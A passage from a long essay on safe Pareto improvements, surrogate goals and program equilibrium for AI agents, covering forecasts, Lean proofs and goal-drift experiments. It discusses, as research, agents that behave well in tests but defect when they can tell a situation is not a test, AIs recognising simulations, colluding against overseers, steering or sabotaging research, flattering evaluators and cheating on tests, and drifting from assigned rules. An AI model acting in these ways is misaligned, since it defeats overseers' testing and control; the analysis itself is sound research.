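Some of these doubts apply to theoretical safety research in general. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research. Mathematicians can check a theorem about surrogate goals, but they can't check in the same way whether a company's later decisions will undermine it. Carlsmith still thinks researchers should continue conceptual work and try to automate it too.

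*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes how empirical researchers can influence AI systems that don't exist yet, for example by building datasets and benchmarks that turn a vague goal into a task many researchers can work on. A theorem about surrogate goals doesn't give an engineer a score to improve. The SPI researchers have moved some way towards this view. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, outsiders at the February workshop stressed the importance of testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and the agenda published in April includes such tests. The outsiders also asked for more work to clarify the concepts.

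But Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the demand that every safety project show a direct link to a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems often have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or safety features that cost too much. By this standard, the six steps for surrogate goals may be too strict a test. Someone who has heard of SPIs might remember them during a crisis, even if no company ever trained a surrogate goal into a model. This looser standard gives the theory more ways to be useful but makes its usefulness harder to check.

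Preferring research with visible results is also risky. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes a researcher, Alice, who works on a hard problem, makes no progress and either quits or loses her funding. Bob works on an easy problem and gets results, so funders keep paying him, even though nobody can tell whether his work will help humanity survive. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems. So slow progress on SPIs proves neither that the work is a waste of time nor that the problem is important.

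### What the proponents can offer

One reply is that an agent may not need retraining, because what DiGiovanni calls a concession-equivalent policy only has to treat both kinds of threat alike. A developer could try to do this with *scaffolding*, meaning the instructions and ordinary software around a model. For example, a separate program could detect threats and give the model instructions for responding. The developer could keep this program when replacing the model, and an auditor could read it.

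This makes the goal easier to build in and keep. But the company could quickly delete the program, so a blackmailer would need some assurance that it was still running and that the model followed it. The company would still have to hear about the idea and approve it.

Another reply is that companies don't need to deploy anything yet. DiGiovanni wants developers to keep the option of using SPIs open where this is easy, and he isn't asking for expensive or far-reaching changes to training. A company can more easily agree to add a clause to its rules, such as an exception for surrogate goals, than to give its agent a new goal. But someone will still have to complete the later steps before the option protects anybody. Waiting is also risky if surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making other commitments about bargaining.

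DiGiovanni plans to reach companies with a written pitch for technical staff who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments but may not know any open-source game theory. The pitch would explain SPIs and describe historical precedents such as "counting coup", a custom in which some Native American warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It would also give examples of mistakes by leading models, identify current practices that might cause SPI lock-out and suggest easy ways to avoid it.

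The pitch directly answers the worry that companies will never hear of the theory, and good examples might help persuade them that it matters. DiGiovanni (2026) explains in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* how he wants to collect such examples and what he would count as a clear mistake. By the summer, the Center had published a brief report on its first tests. But other parts of the pitch depend on unfinished research into what makes agents willing to use SPIs.

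Scaffolding, an open option or a pitch would not stop people from bargaining harder once they know that conflict will harm them less. The agenda lists as an open question which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to an AI that already has a surrogate goal. If they had to leave it nearly all of them, a company would have to give up control over how hard its agent bargains, which is a much bigger demand than adding one clause to a rule.

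## The case for leaving the theory to later AI systems

Even if companies would use good theory, developing it now might waste researchers' time. If a proof takes a researcher six months today and an AI could produce it in an afternoon in 2029, the researcher would do better to spend those months on something else.

Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument about alignment research as a whole. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he favors building AIs that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, then having them help with the rest. He used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, but he now calls that the wrong question. People are slow and scarce compared with AIs, and nobody expects them to design superintelligence without AI help either.

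The theory of AI conflict looks like a good candidate for leaving to later AI systems. Very few people work on it, and most of the work needs no laboratory. The theory is also unlikely to matter much until AIs can make serious commitments, and AIs that can do that may also be good theorists.

If the important decisions will be made before later AI systems can develop the theory, the argument favors working on it now. Once an AI has locked its successor into a demand, a better AI may prove that the resulting fight was avoidable, but only work done before the commitment could have helped prevent it.

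### Which comes first

A toy formula makes the trade-off exact. Let L be the date when people or AIs lock in the decisions that matter, and let A be the date when AI can do the theory reliably. Let V be the value of having the theory in time, and s the share of V that early work keeps as a starting point for the AIs.

> Value of present work = V × [P(L before A) + P(A before L) × s]

If the decisions (L) come first, present work keeps its full value V because nothing could have replaced it. If A comes first, AIs redo most of the work and only the share s of that value remains. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that L comes first and that s is 0.1. Present work is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of V, and most of that comes from the case in which L comes first.

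The table shows how the result changes with other made-up numbers.

| Chance that L comes first | s = 0.02 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12V | 0.19V | 0.37V |
| 20% | 0.22V | 0.28V | 0.44V |
| 50% | 0.51V | 0.55V | 0.65V |

So the case for waiting is strong only if L is very unlikely to come first and AIs would gain little from a head start. If no company would ever use the theory, V is close to zero, and so is every value in the table.

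The formula depends on the order of the two dates, so faster AI progress doesn't automatically favour waiting. The same progress that brings A forward also produces AIs that can negotiate and make binding commitments, which brings L forward. If both dates move from 2034 to 2029, the formula gives the same answer, but people have five fewer years to finish the work.

There is some reason to fear that L comes first, because an agent can make a crude commitment with only a short program and an owner willing to be bound by it, whereas reliable theory takes much more skill. But companies could refuse to let their AIs make irrevocable commitments until better AIs have studied such commitments. That would delay L without any new theorems, provided that rivals did the same.

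Even if a capable AI exists by date A, someone must also give it the problem, trust its answer and act on it before L.

### How soon AI might do the work

Forecasts of A vary widely, partly because they concern different abilities. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. It also says it has reached an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI chose the target and measured its own progress, so both are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

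Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), forecasters at AI Futures, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is a six- to eightfold increase each year.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). But the definition requires an AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could be an excellent game theorist long before it met that standard.

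Mathematics gives more direct evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

For proving theorems, then, A may be close or may already have passed. But theorists also have to choose definitions and judge arguments that no software can check, and AI might not learn to do these things until much later.

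### Proofs that a machine can check

Duclaux and colleagues show how much of the mathematical work AI can already do. They answered a question Critch and colleagues had left open: what happens when DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, meets CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

The solution is to swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere.

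1. The swap turns each program into the other.
2. It also turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. So DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD will cooperate exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that DUPOC will defect.
3. If both find their proofs, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. If neither does, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.
4. If both found their proofs, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates when in fact it defects. That is impossible in a sound proof system, so neither finds a proof.

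DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, no matter how long the proofs are allowed to be. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, DUPOC's owner gets 5 and CUPOD's owner gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues stated that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone once its search limit is large enough. If the program defects, "if I cooperate" is false, so the whole conditional is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove the conditional, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Experts can easily get this kind of reasoning wrong, so it helps to have a machine check it.

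The team formalized the whole theory in Lean, in about 159,000 lines containing about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, and the project took about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs without the verification growing too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of this result, and the team proved a weaker one that is sufficient for the theory.

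Duclaux and colleagues still did the conceptual work themselves, designing the definitions, the statements to prove and the overall structure. They report using AI to check mathematical arguments and give feedback on their methods, but not to propose hypotheses, interpret the experimental results or set the research direction.

The result depends heavily on the choice of definitions. Step 2 of the argument works because the team built a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. The system represents them by the numbers 0 and 1 without fixing which is which, and every symbol counts equally towards the length of a proof. Critch and colleagues had not specified their system in this detail, so the new result settles their problem for one particular system. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions are the right ones. To trust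 the results, a reader still has to examine ten basic definitions, though not the other 159,000 lines.

The agents and the team also failed to settle some questions. In nine of the library's 78 pairings of programs, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs of consistency must be.

### Arguments that nobody can check

Proof alone can't settle most of the open questions in the theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). For example, researchers disagree about whether an SPI needs foreknowledge independence, the condition that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known the other side wouldn't take part. The proof checker Lean could check what follows from requiring or dropping this condition, but someone has to decide whether the condition captures what a sensible negotiator would worry about.

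In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question "conceptual" if it has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on it by considering arguments. They reason that judging a particular objection is easier than settling the question. People who disagree about utilitarianism, for instance, can often agree that some objection to it is relevant or that another rests on a mistake.

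Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Human experts gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how central the disputed point is. A language model then rates the same critiques and is judged by how closely its scores match the human ones.

In one of the texts, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique between 0 and 0.05, since the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the experts scored at 0.95 or above, is that the *second* premise makes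 a moral claim, because it implies that her moral beliefs are true.

Newer models were generally better at ranking critiques. On a measure of how often and how badly a model puts two critiques in the wrong order, random scoring got 0.173, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 got 0.152 and GPT-5 got 0.080. This supports the case for waiting, because it suggests that conceptual judgement improves with general ability.

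But extra reasoning time made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's score improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn to reason at length mainly on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers, and that this skill doesn't transfer to other tasks. If they are right, 722 mathematics manuscripts are weak evidence about when AI will be able to judge definitions.

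These results are also out of date, because the newest models tested are from August 2025. Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, because Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the main ranking measures agreement with her. A model could also do well partly by recognising style, since the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, while those written by models are more often weak. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a later version of the dataset, with 763 critiques, to check whether a different kind of training changed models' judgement, by comparing their ratings before and after it.

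### Why checking may hold AI back

Carlsmith describes three kinds of research that differ in how easily people can evaluate them. The easiest is what he calls "number go up", where a single score shows whether the work succeeded. For example, Anthropic chose ten alignment failures to study, such as a model that gives in to a user's false belief, and set up a scoring metric and an evaluation procedure for them. People also evaluate normal science well, but they evaluate conceptual research less well. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, so an AI's theorems should be easier to trust than its choice of definitions.

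Leaving the theory to later AI systems is of little use if nobody can tell whether to trust what they produce. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as choosing which research directions to pursue. The UK government's AI Security Institute expects the problem to be worse when AI does the work than when people do. Training and selection can leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Those mistakes may not resemble human ones, and the AI's arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Several AIs with the same training may also make the same mistake, so a second opinion from another AI adds less than one from another person.

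Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks leading models are already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he points out that conceptual research doesn't have to wait for slow physical experiments. He also thinks AIs could automate empirical research first and use the results to improve the methods for checking other research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. These tests would give good evidence about the kinds of error people already understand, but weaker evidence about kinds nobody has thought of.

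### Preparing to delegate

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to leave only part of the theory to AI. DiGiovanni plans to work now on questions that bear on lock-out, and to leave to AI assistants those that seem less urgent or harder to make progress on. One question left for the assistants is how an AI's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to use SPIs. The formula supports this division, since present work is most valuable on questions whose answers people will need before A.

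He reports that current models help with some tasks but are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. This is an informal impression from April 2026, and he expects that the number of tasks they can help with might soon grow quickly. His impression is still some evidence, because he and his colleagues know the subject well enough to notice mistakes that other users would miss.

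One of the two bottlenecks that most concern Carlsmith is the difficulty of knowing which tasks to trust an AI with when nobody can quickly check the answers. He calls this an evaluation failure. It includes AIs that flatter the evaluator's existing views, AIs that cheat on the test, and work that leaves the evaluator with no idea what to think.

The other is a shortage of material and tools specific to SPIs. Carlsmith divides such shortages into "data-scarcity", where there are too few good examples and too few experts to give feedback, and "shlep-scarcity", where nobody has done the tedious work of setting AI up for a particular task. Both are problems for SPI research because so few people do it.

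To deal with the evaluation problem, DiGiovanni and his colleagues are developing a benchmark that tracks which parts of SPI research AI can do. Its tasks would include:

- finding where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs"
- telling important objections from ones that only sound plausible
- reproducing unpublished results, including finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims
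- turning informal ideas about SPIs into mathematics and proving results about them
- helping to evaluate other models' or people's work on these tasks.

The benchmark should show which tasks an AI can do alone and when it should consult a person on the rest. Unpublished results suit this because a model can't have memorised them from its training data. For now, the Center plans to keep the benchmark private, because companies that trained on it might improve AI's conceptual reasoning in general, which could also be used for harm. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the Center's verdicts, and companies can't use the benchmark to make their models better at this research.

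The researchers also plan to save examples of helpful AI work and of convincing arguments with subtle flaws, write up well-defined questions for AI to answer, and spell out what they count as good research. They want to focus on things that better models won't provide by themselves. This preparation could be worthwhile even if it produces no new theory. If it brought A forward enough to cut the chance that L comes first from 20% to 15%, the chance that AI has the theory ready in time would rise by five percentage points, a gain of 0.05V.

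DiGiovanni worries less about AIs deliberately sabotaging the research, since SPIs are meant to benefit every party, including a misaligned AI. This is reasonable for the basic idea, but less reassuring for the SPI selection problem, where an AI might gain by steering researchers towards the version that suits it best.

Delegating the theory to AI therefore still requires people who understand it. If today's few SPI researchers moved to other work until AI could take over, hardly anyone would be able to write the benchmark, explain what a good answer looks like or notice that an AI had proved an impressive theorem about the wrong definition.

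## Whether neural agents meet the theory's assumptions

The theory's theorems apply only to players that can read each other, each decide as a single agent, and have fixed payoffs. An agent built on a language model may meet none of these assumptions. How much this matters depends on how the proofs use each assumption and whether a weaker one would suffice.

### Why published weights aren't readable code

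Program equilibrium needs readable code so that B can't secretly switch to a program that defects. Suppose B's developer publishes the weights of a neural network instead. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's weights into another takes far too much computation, and that weights are a poor description of behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer together with their connections changes the file but none of the outputs, so a copy-checking program would defect against a network that behaves identically. Conversely, a small change to the weights can add a bad behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models write strategies as ordinary source code.

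Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside neural networks, doesn't yet close this gap. It can show that an internal feature is active on the inputs researchers examine, and that changing the feature changes the output. This is evidence about how the model works, but FairBot needs a proof of what its opponent will do in this particular game, perhaps after 50 pages of negotiation. Evidence from other inputs doesn't rule out an exception. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability to help agents reason about one another, but in late 2026 they still describe the step from toy programs to large language models as future work.

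### Where code is readable and binding

Much of a deployed agent is ordinary software, and some of it can make commitments that outsiders can check.

| Device | What an outsider can check | What could undo the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A script that makes the final decision | Every rule in the script | The owner overrules or replaces it |
| Scaffolding around a model | The fixed rules, but not how the model acts within them | The model finds a way round the rules, or the owner edits them |
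| A smart contract | Every rule in the contract | False information about the outside world, or a bug |
| Attested hardware | Which program or weights the machine is running | A security flaw, or an owner who switches the machine off |

A smart contract is a program that usually runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, so neither party can easily stop or alter the program alone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes smart contracts as more promising in the short term than commitments that depend on courts or public announcements. For example, two companies, A and B, could each deposit $1 million in a contract that would pay B's deposit to A if B's agent broke their deal.

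A smart contract can act only on information that reaches it in digital form. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses hypothetical agents that run AI companies and commit not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. A smart contract could hold their deposits, but somebody would still have to report honestly what each company had built.

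Attested hardware contains a chip that signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded. Dafoe and colleagues listed trusted hardware alongside smart contracts as a way to delegate conditional commitments to machines. The signature helps establish that the disclosed program is the one in use, which reading the program can't show. But if that program is a neural network, the signature identifies its weights without revealing how the network will behave.

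Companies may also refuse to disclose their code. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) discusses cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, with which a company could prove a claim about its program without publishing it. The paper also raises the questions of how secure these commitment devices are and whether AIs would still coordinate reliably given the devices' weaknesses.

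A commitment in ordinary language can cover more situations than code, but someone has to interpret it. If another language model does so, the parties need to know how that model will behave, just as they need to know how each other will behave. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested both kinds of contract and found that language-model agents could cooperate better with contracts they had negotiated themselves than with ordinary trading alone.

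### Cooperating with similar agents

Agents that can't read each other may still know how similar they are, for instance because they run the same base model. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each policy receives only a number that measures how much the two policies differ.

In one example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

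If both players choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose B lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so B's policy defects 20% of the time and A's defects 10% of the time. B gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from A's, which leaves it with 2.9 instead of 3. B therefore has no reason to lower its threshold, even though neither policy has read the other.

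Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0.5, for example, each policy cooperates half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support every individually rational outcome, even if that number can only be 0 or 1. In the proof, the number is 0 if the other player submitted the agreed policy and 1 if they didn't. Someone still has to inspect the policies, but a trusted mediator can do this so that the players don't have to.

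More natural measures support fewer outcomes, which makes it easier to choose between equilibria. Suppose a game is symmetric and each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. Then, under some conditions on the measure, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The idea of the proof is that a player who gets less could copy the other's policy. The theorem rules out unequal outcomes like the one where B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60% of the time. It doesn't cover Chicken, because the benefit of daring depends on what the other driver does.

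Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. Full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs without preparation, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and against random policies. The networks then partially cooperated in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

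The networks cooperated almost fully before they started training against each other, and less afterwards. They had also learned to distinguish copies from random policies, which is much easier than recognising an opponent trained to look similar.

### Simulating the other player

Published weights are much better suited to simulation than to reading. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to find out what the other will do.

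In one example, Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI invest it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to defect, it steals everything, so Alice loses $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank and both gain nothing.

Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI in a sandbox first. There is an equilibrium in which the company's AI defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating. The company gets $25,000 on average whether its AI cooperates or defects (for defection, $150,000 × 1/6), and Alice gains $16,250 on average. If simulation cost $3,500, the AI would defect 3.5% of the time, but Alice would still simulate it five times out of six. The equilibrium in which she expects theft and keeps her money still exists.

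Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to a better outcome is a lack of trust in one player, and simulating that player takes few resources, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can do harm. For example, suppose two business partners would keep their profits behind a password that one of them chooses. If the other can simulate that choice, the partner choosing the password will expect theft and refuse to start the business.

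Simulation is also a poor remedy for Chicken. A driver who always simulates the other before choosing will swerve if the other dares. The other driver can therefore dare safely and get 5, while the simulating driver gets 1. This avoids a crash, but the driver who gets 1 might well refuse to simulate.

The model assumes a perfect simulation that predicts even the results of random choices. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and their behaviour also depends on the prompt, the conversation so far and the tools they can use. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) addresses the randomness. Kovařík and colleagues also mention that the other side could supply fake code or change the code afterwards, and that a capable AI might recognise that it is in a simulation. Attested hardware could help with fake or changed code, but not with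 an AI recognising the simulation.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues offer a more general model of partial transparency. Each player chooses a program from a finite set. The program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. This belief assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might be. A *transparency map* determines which belief the program receives for each actual opponent. If the belief always puts 100% on the correct program, the model reduces to the ordinary program game. If the map gives the same belief for every opponent, the program gets no information about which one it faces.

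In the model, partial information is useless if both players have *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if, for any program they submit and any belief it receives, they could replace it with one that takes any action they like but looks the same to the opponent. The outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which nobody chooses a program at random, are then exactly the pure equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

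A developer could publish 99% of an agent's code and achieve nothing if the remaining 1% determines whether the agent defects. Testing has the same weakness. If A tests B's model on 1,000 sample negotiations, B can submit a model that behaves well in all of them and defects in any negotiation it can distinguish from a test.

The experiments use a library of eight programs. The table shows whether the program in each row cooperates (C) or defects (D) against the program in each column when each can identify the other with certainty.

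| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TitForTatBot** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
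| **DUPOC** | C | D | C | D | D | D | C | D |
| **CUPOD** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The result that DUPOC defects against DBot and EBot assumes one answer to the unsolved question about the length of consistency proofs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random between CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. There, the players both cooperate 61% of the time and get an average payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DUPOC with probability at least one ninth, because defectors must face some chance of punishment.

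Duclaux and colleagues used *replicator dynamics* to see which equilibrium a population might reach. In this model, a program becomes more common when it earns more than average. Every population they simulated with full transparency became fully cooperative, usually with a mixture of DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. With the opposite answer to the question about proofs, 95.9% of populations became fully cooperative.

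They then varied transparency, the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. They also varied the programs' *caution*. A program cooperates only if it assigns at least this much probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Suppose DUPOC assigns a 60% probability to facing another DUPOC and 40% to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution is 0.5 but defects if its caution is 0.7.

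In the main results, full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals were based on similarity of code instead. Programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended up defecting, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

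A developer can't use these numbers to decide how transparent a real agent should be, because they come from one symmetric game with eight short programs, all known to every player. A company that trains a neural network could instead choose from an enormous number of others, some of which differ from it only in when they defect. The threshold is also less clear-cut if the question about proofs has the opposite answer, although high transparency still leads to cooperation. The theorem about undetectable deviations is more useful because it shows what a signal has to reveal. But any signal that makes it easier for AIs to cooperate may be unwelcome to their overseers, since it could also help the AIs collude against them.

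### Who the player is

In game theory, each player has its own payoffs and chooses one strategy. This makes it clear who gains from a change of program and whose promise counts.

The player is harder to identify when a company runs 200 copies of a model, some of which direct their own subagents. One subagent might promise a supplier an exclusive contract while another promises the same to a rival supplier. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that, during the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This is irrational if each run is a separate player whose goal is to succeed, but rational if the whole group is one player. A theorist has to choose between these descriptions before calculating an equilibrium.

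Prompts cause a similar problem. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to maximise an investment fund's profits, then told them in the next message, from the user, to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually didn't. Newer models may do better, but in a negotiation the other side writes much of what an agent reads. In a program game, the opponent's code can affect what a program does but can't change which program is running, a distinction that is hard to maintain with a language model.

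Program equilibrium requires less unity within an agent than this suggests, because the payoffs belong to whoever chooses the programs. A shipping company's subagents can disagree about everything as long as only one script can sign a contract for a berth. The port needs to know that no other part of the system can sign or break that contract.

### Goals that move

The theorems assume fixed payoffs, which determine whether a player would gain by switching programs and whether two games are isomorphic. A surrogate goal also has to last as long as the threats it is meant to deflect.

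A language model gets its goals partly from training and partly from its instructions, so a new model version or a new prompt may change them. The goals can also change during a task, which researchers call goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave four models from 2024 a simulated fund to manage. The agents received a goal, such as maximising profits, followed by news and emails that favoured a rival goal, such as cutting emissions. The drift score is the fall in the share of money an agent invests in line with its original goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When a weakly worded prompt told the agents to maximise profits, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The team's *Technical Report* (2025) on the same experiments adds that telling an agent to completely ignore the rival goal reduced drift in every model.

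Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, mostly from 2025, and almost all of them showed no drift over 30 rounds. The results were worse when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, although only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version of the test with a planned change of goal.

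In another test, the goal in the system prompt changed from profits to emissions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profits. If a company tried to add a surrogate goal to a running agent this way, the agent's history might outweigh the new instruction.

Drift can also have a predictable direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule put speed ahead of a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by step 9. It broke the opposite rule, which put security first, far less often. Two of the three models also tended to abandon rules that went against privacy, whereas the third, Grok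 Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy.

Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security problem. A negotiator could similarly try to learn which values an agent holds most strongly and describe a concession as a way to protect them. The agent's payoffs would then depend partly on what its opponent said, which none of the program games above allow.

As with unity, a script helps because it has no goals that could drift. The people who choose it only need to know what they want for as long as the commitment lasts. But a script can't handle negotiations that nobody foresaw, which are the ones people would most want a language model to handle.

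### Whether safe Pareto improvements need less

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) assume less about agents in some respects. In a token game, the players only have to avoid dominated actions, treat isomorphic games alike and keep their commitment. Unlike renegotiation programs, they don't have to read each other's code.

Treating isomorphic games alike is a strong requirement for a language model. Writing "dare" on a piece of paper may seem less dangerous to a model than driving at another car, even after the players rescale the payoffs to keep its incentives the same. Unity matters here too, because if a company would send an aggressive agent to the real dispute but lets a gentler one write on the paper, the token game no longer reflects what would have happened in the real one.

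Small inconsistencies may be tolerable, although they remove the guarantee that the token game improves the outcome. If each driver dares with probability q, each gets 3 − 12q² on average in ordinary Chicken and 4 − 6q² in the token game with the option to concede. Drivers who dare one time in six in ordinary Chicken get about 2.67. If the token game makes them bolder, they still do better than that as long as each dares less than about 47% of the time.

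A surrogate goal is more vulnerable, because it works only if the agent still cares about burnt money after a blackmailer has spent an hour trying to persuade it not to.

### What would settle it

A good test of transparency would involve two teams. One gets whatever a real counterpart would get, such as the weights, a test version or a signed statement from the hardware. The other secretly changes the agent so that it breaks its promise in some situation. If the first team usually detects such changes with reasonable effort, conditional cooperation could work without full readability. If it usually misses them, the agent can deviate almost undetectably, and partial transparency offers little.

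To test the assumption behind SPIs, an experimenter could give an agent the same game with different wording, rescaled payoffs and different prompts, and repeat the test with a newer version of the model. The agent should play the same way each time, even after a long conversation with an opponent trying to change its mind. In the Chicken example, it would be harmless if the drivers dared 20% of the time on paper and 17% on the road, but daring 60% of the time on paper would leave both worse off than if they had never adopted the SPI.

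## Experiments that put the theory into language models

Experiments can test whether agents do what a theorem about program equilibrium predicts when its conditions roughly hold, though they can't refute the theorem itself. The experiment in which neural networks partially cooperated with similar opponents was one such test. In most experiments with language models, researchers instead build a mechanism that the theory proposes to see whether it works, or use a game from the theory to see how models play it.

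### A surrogate goal in a language model

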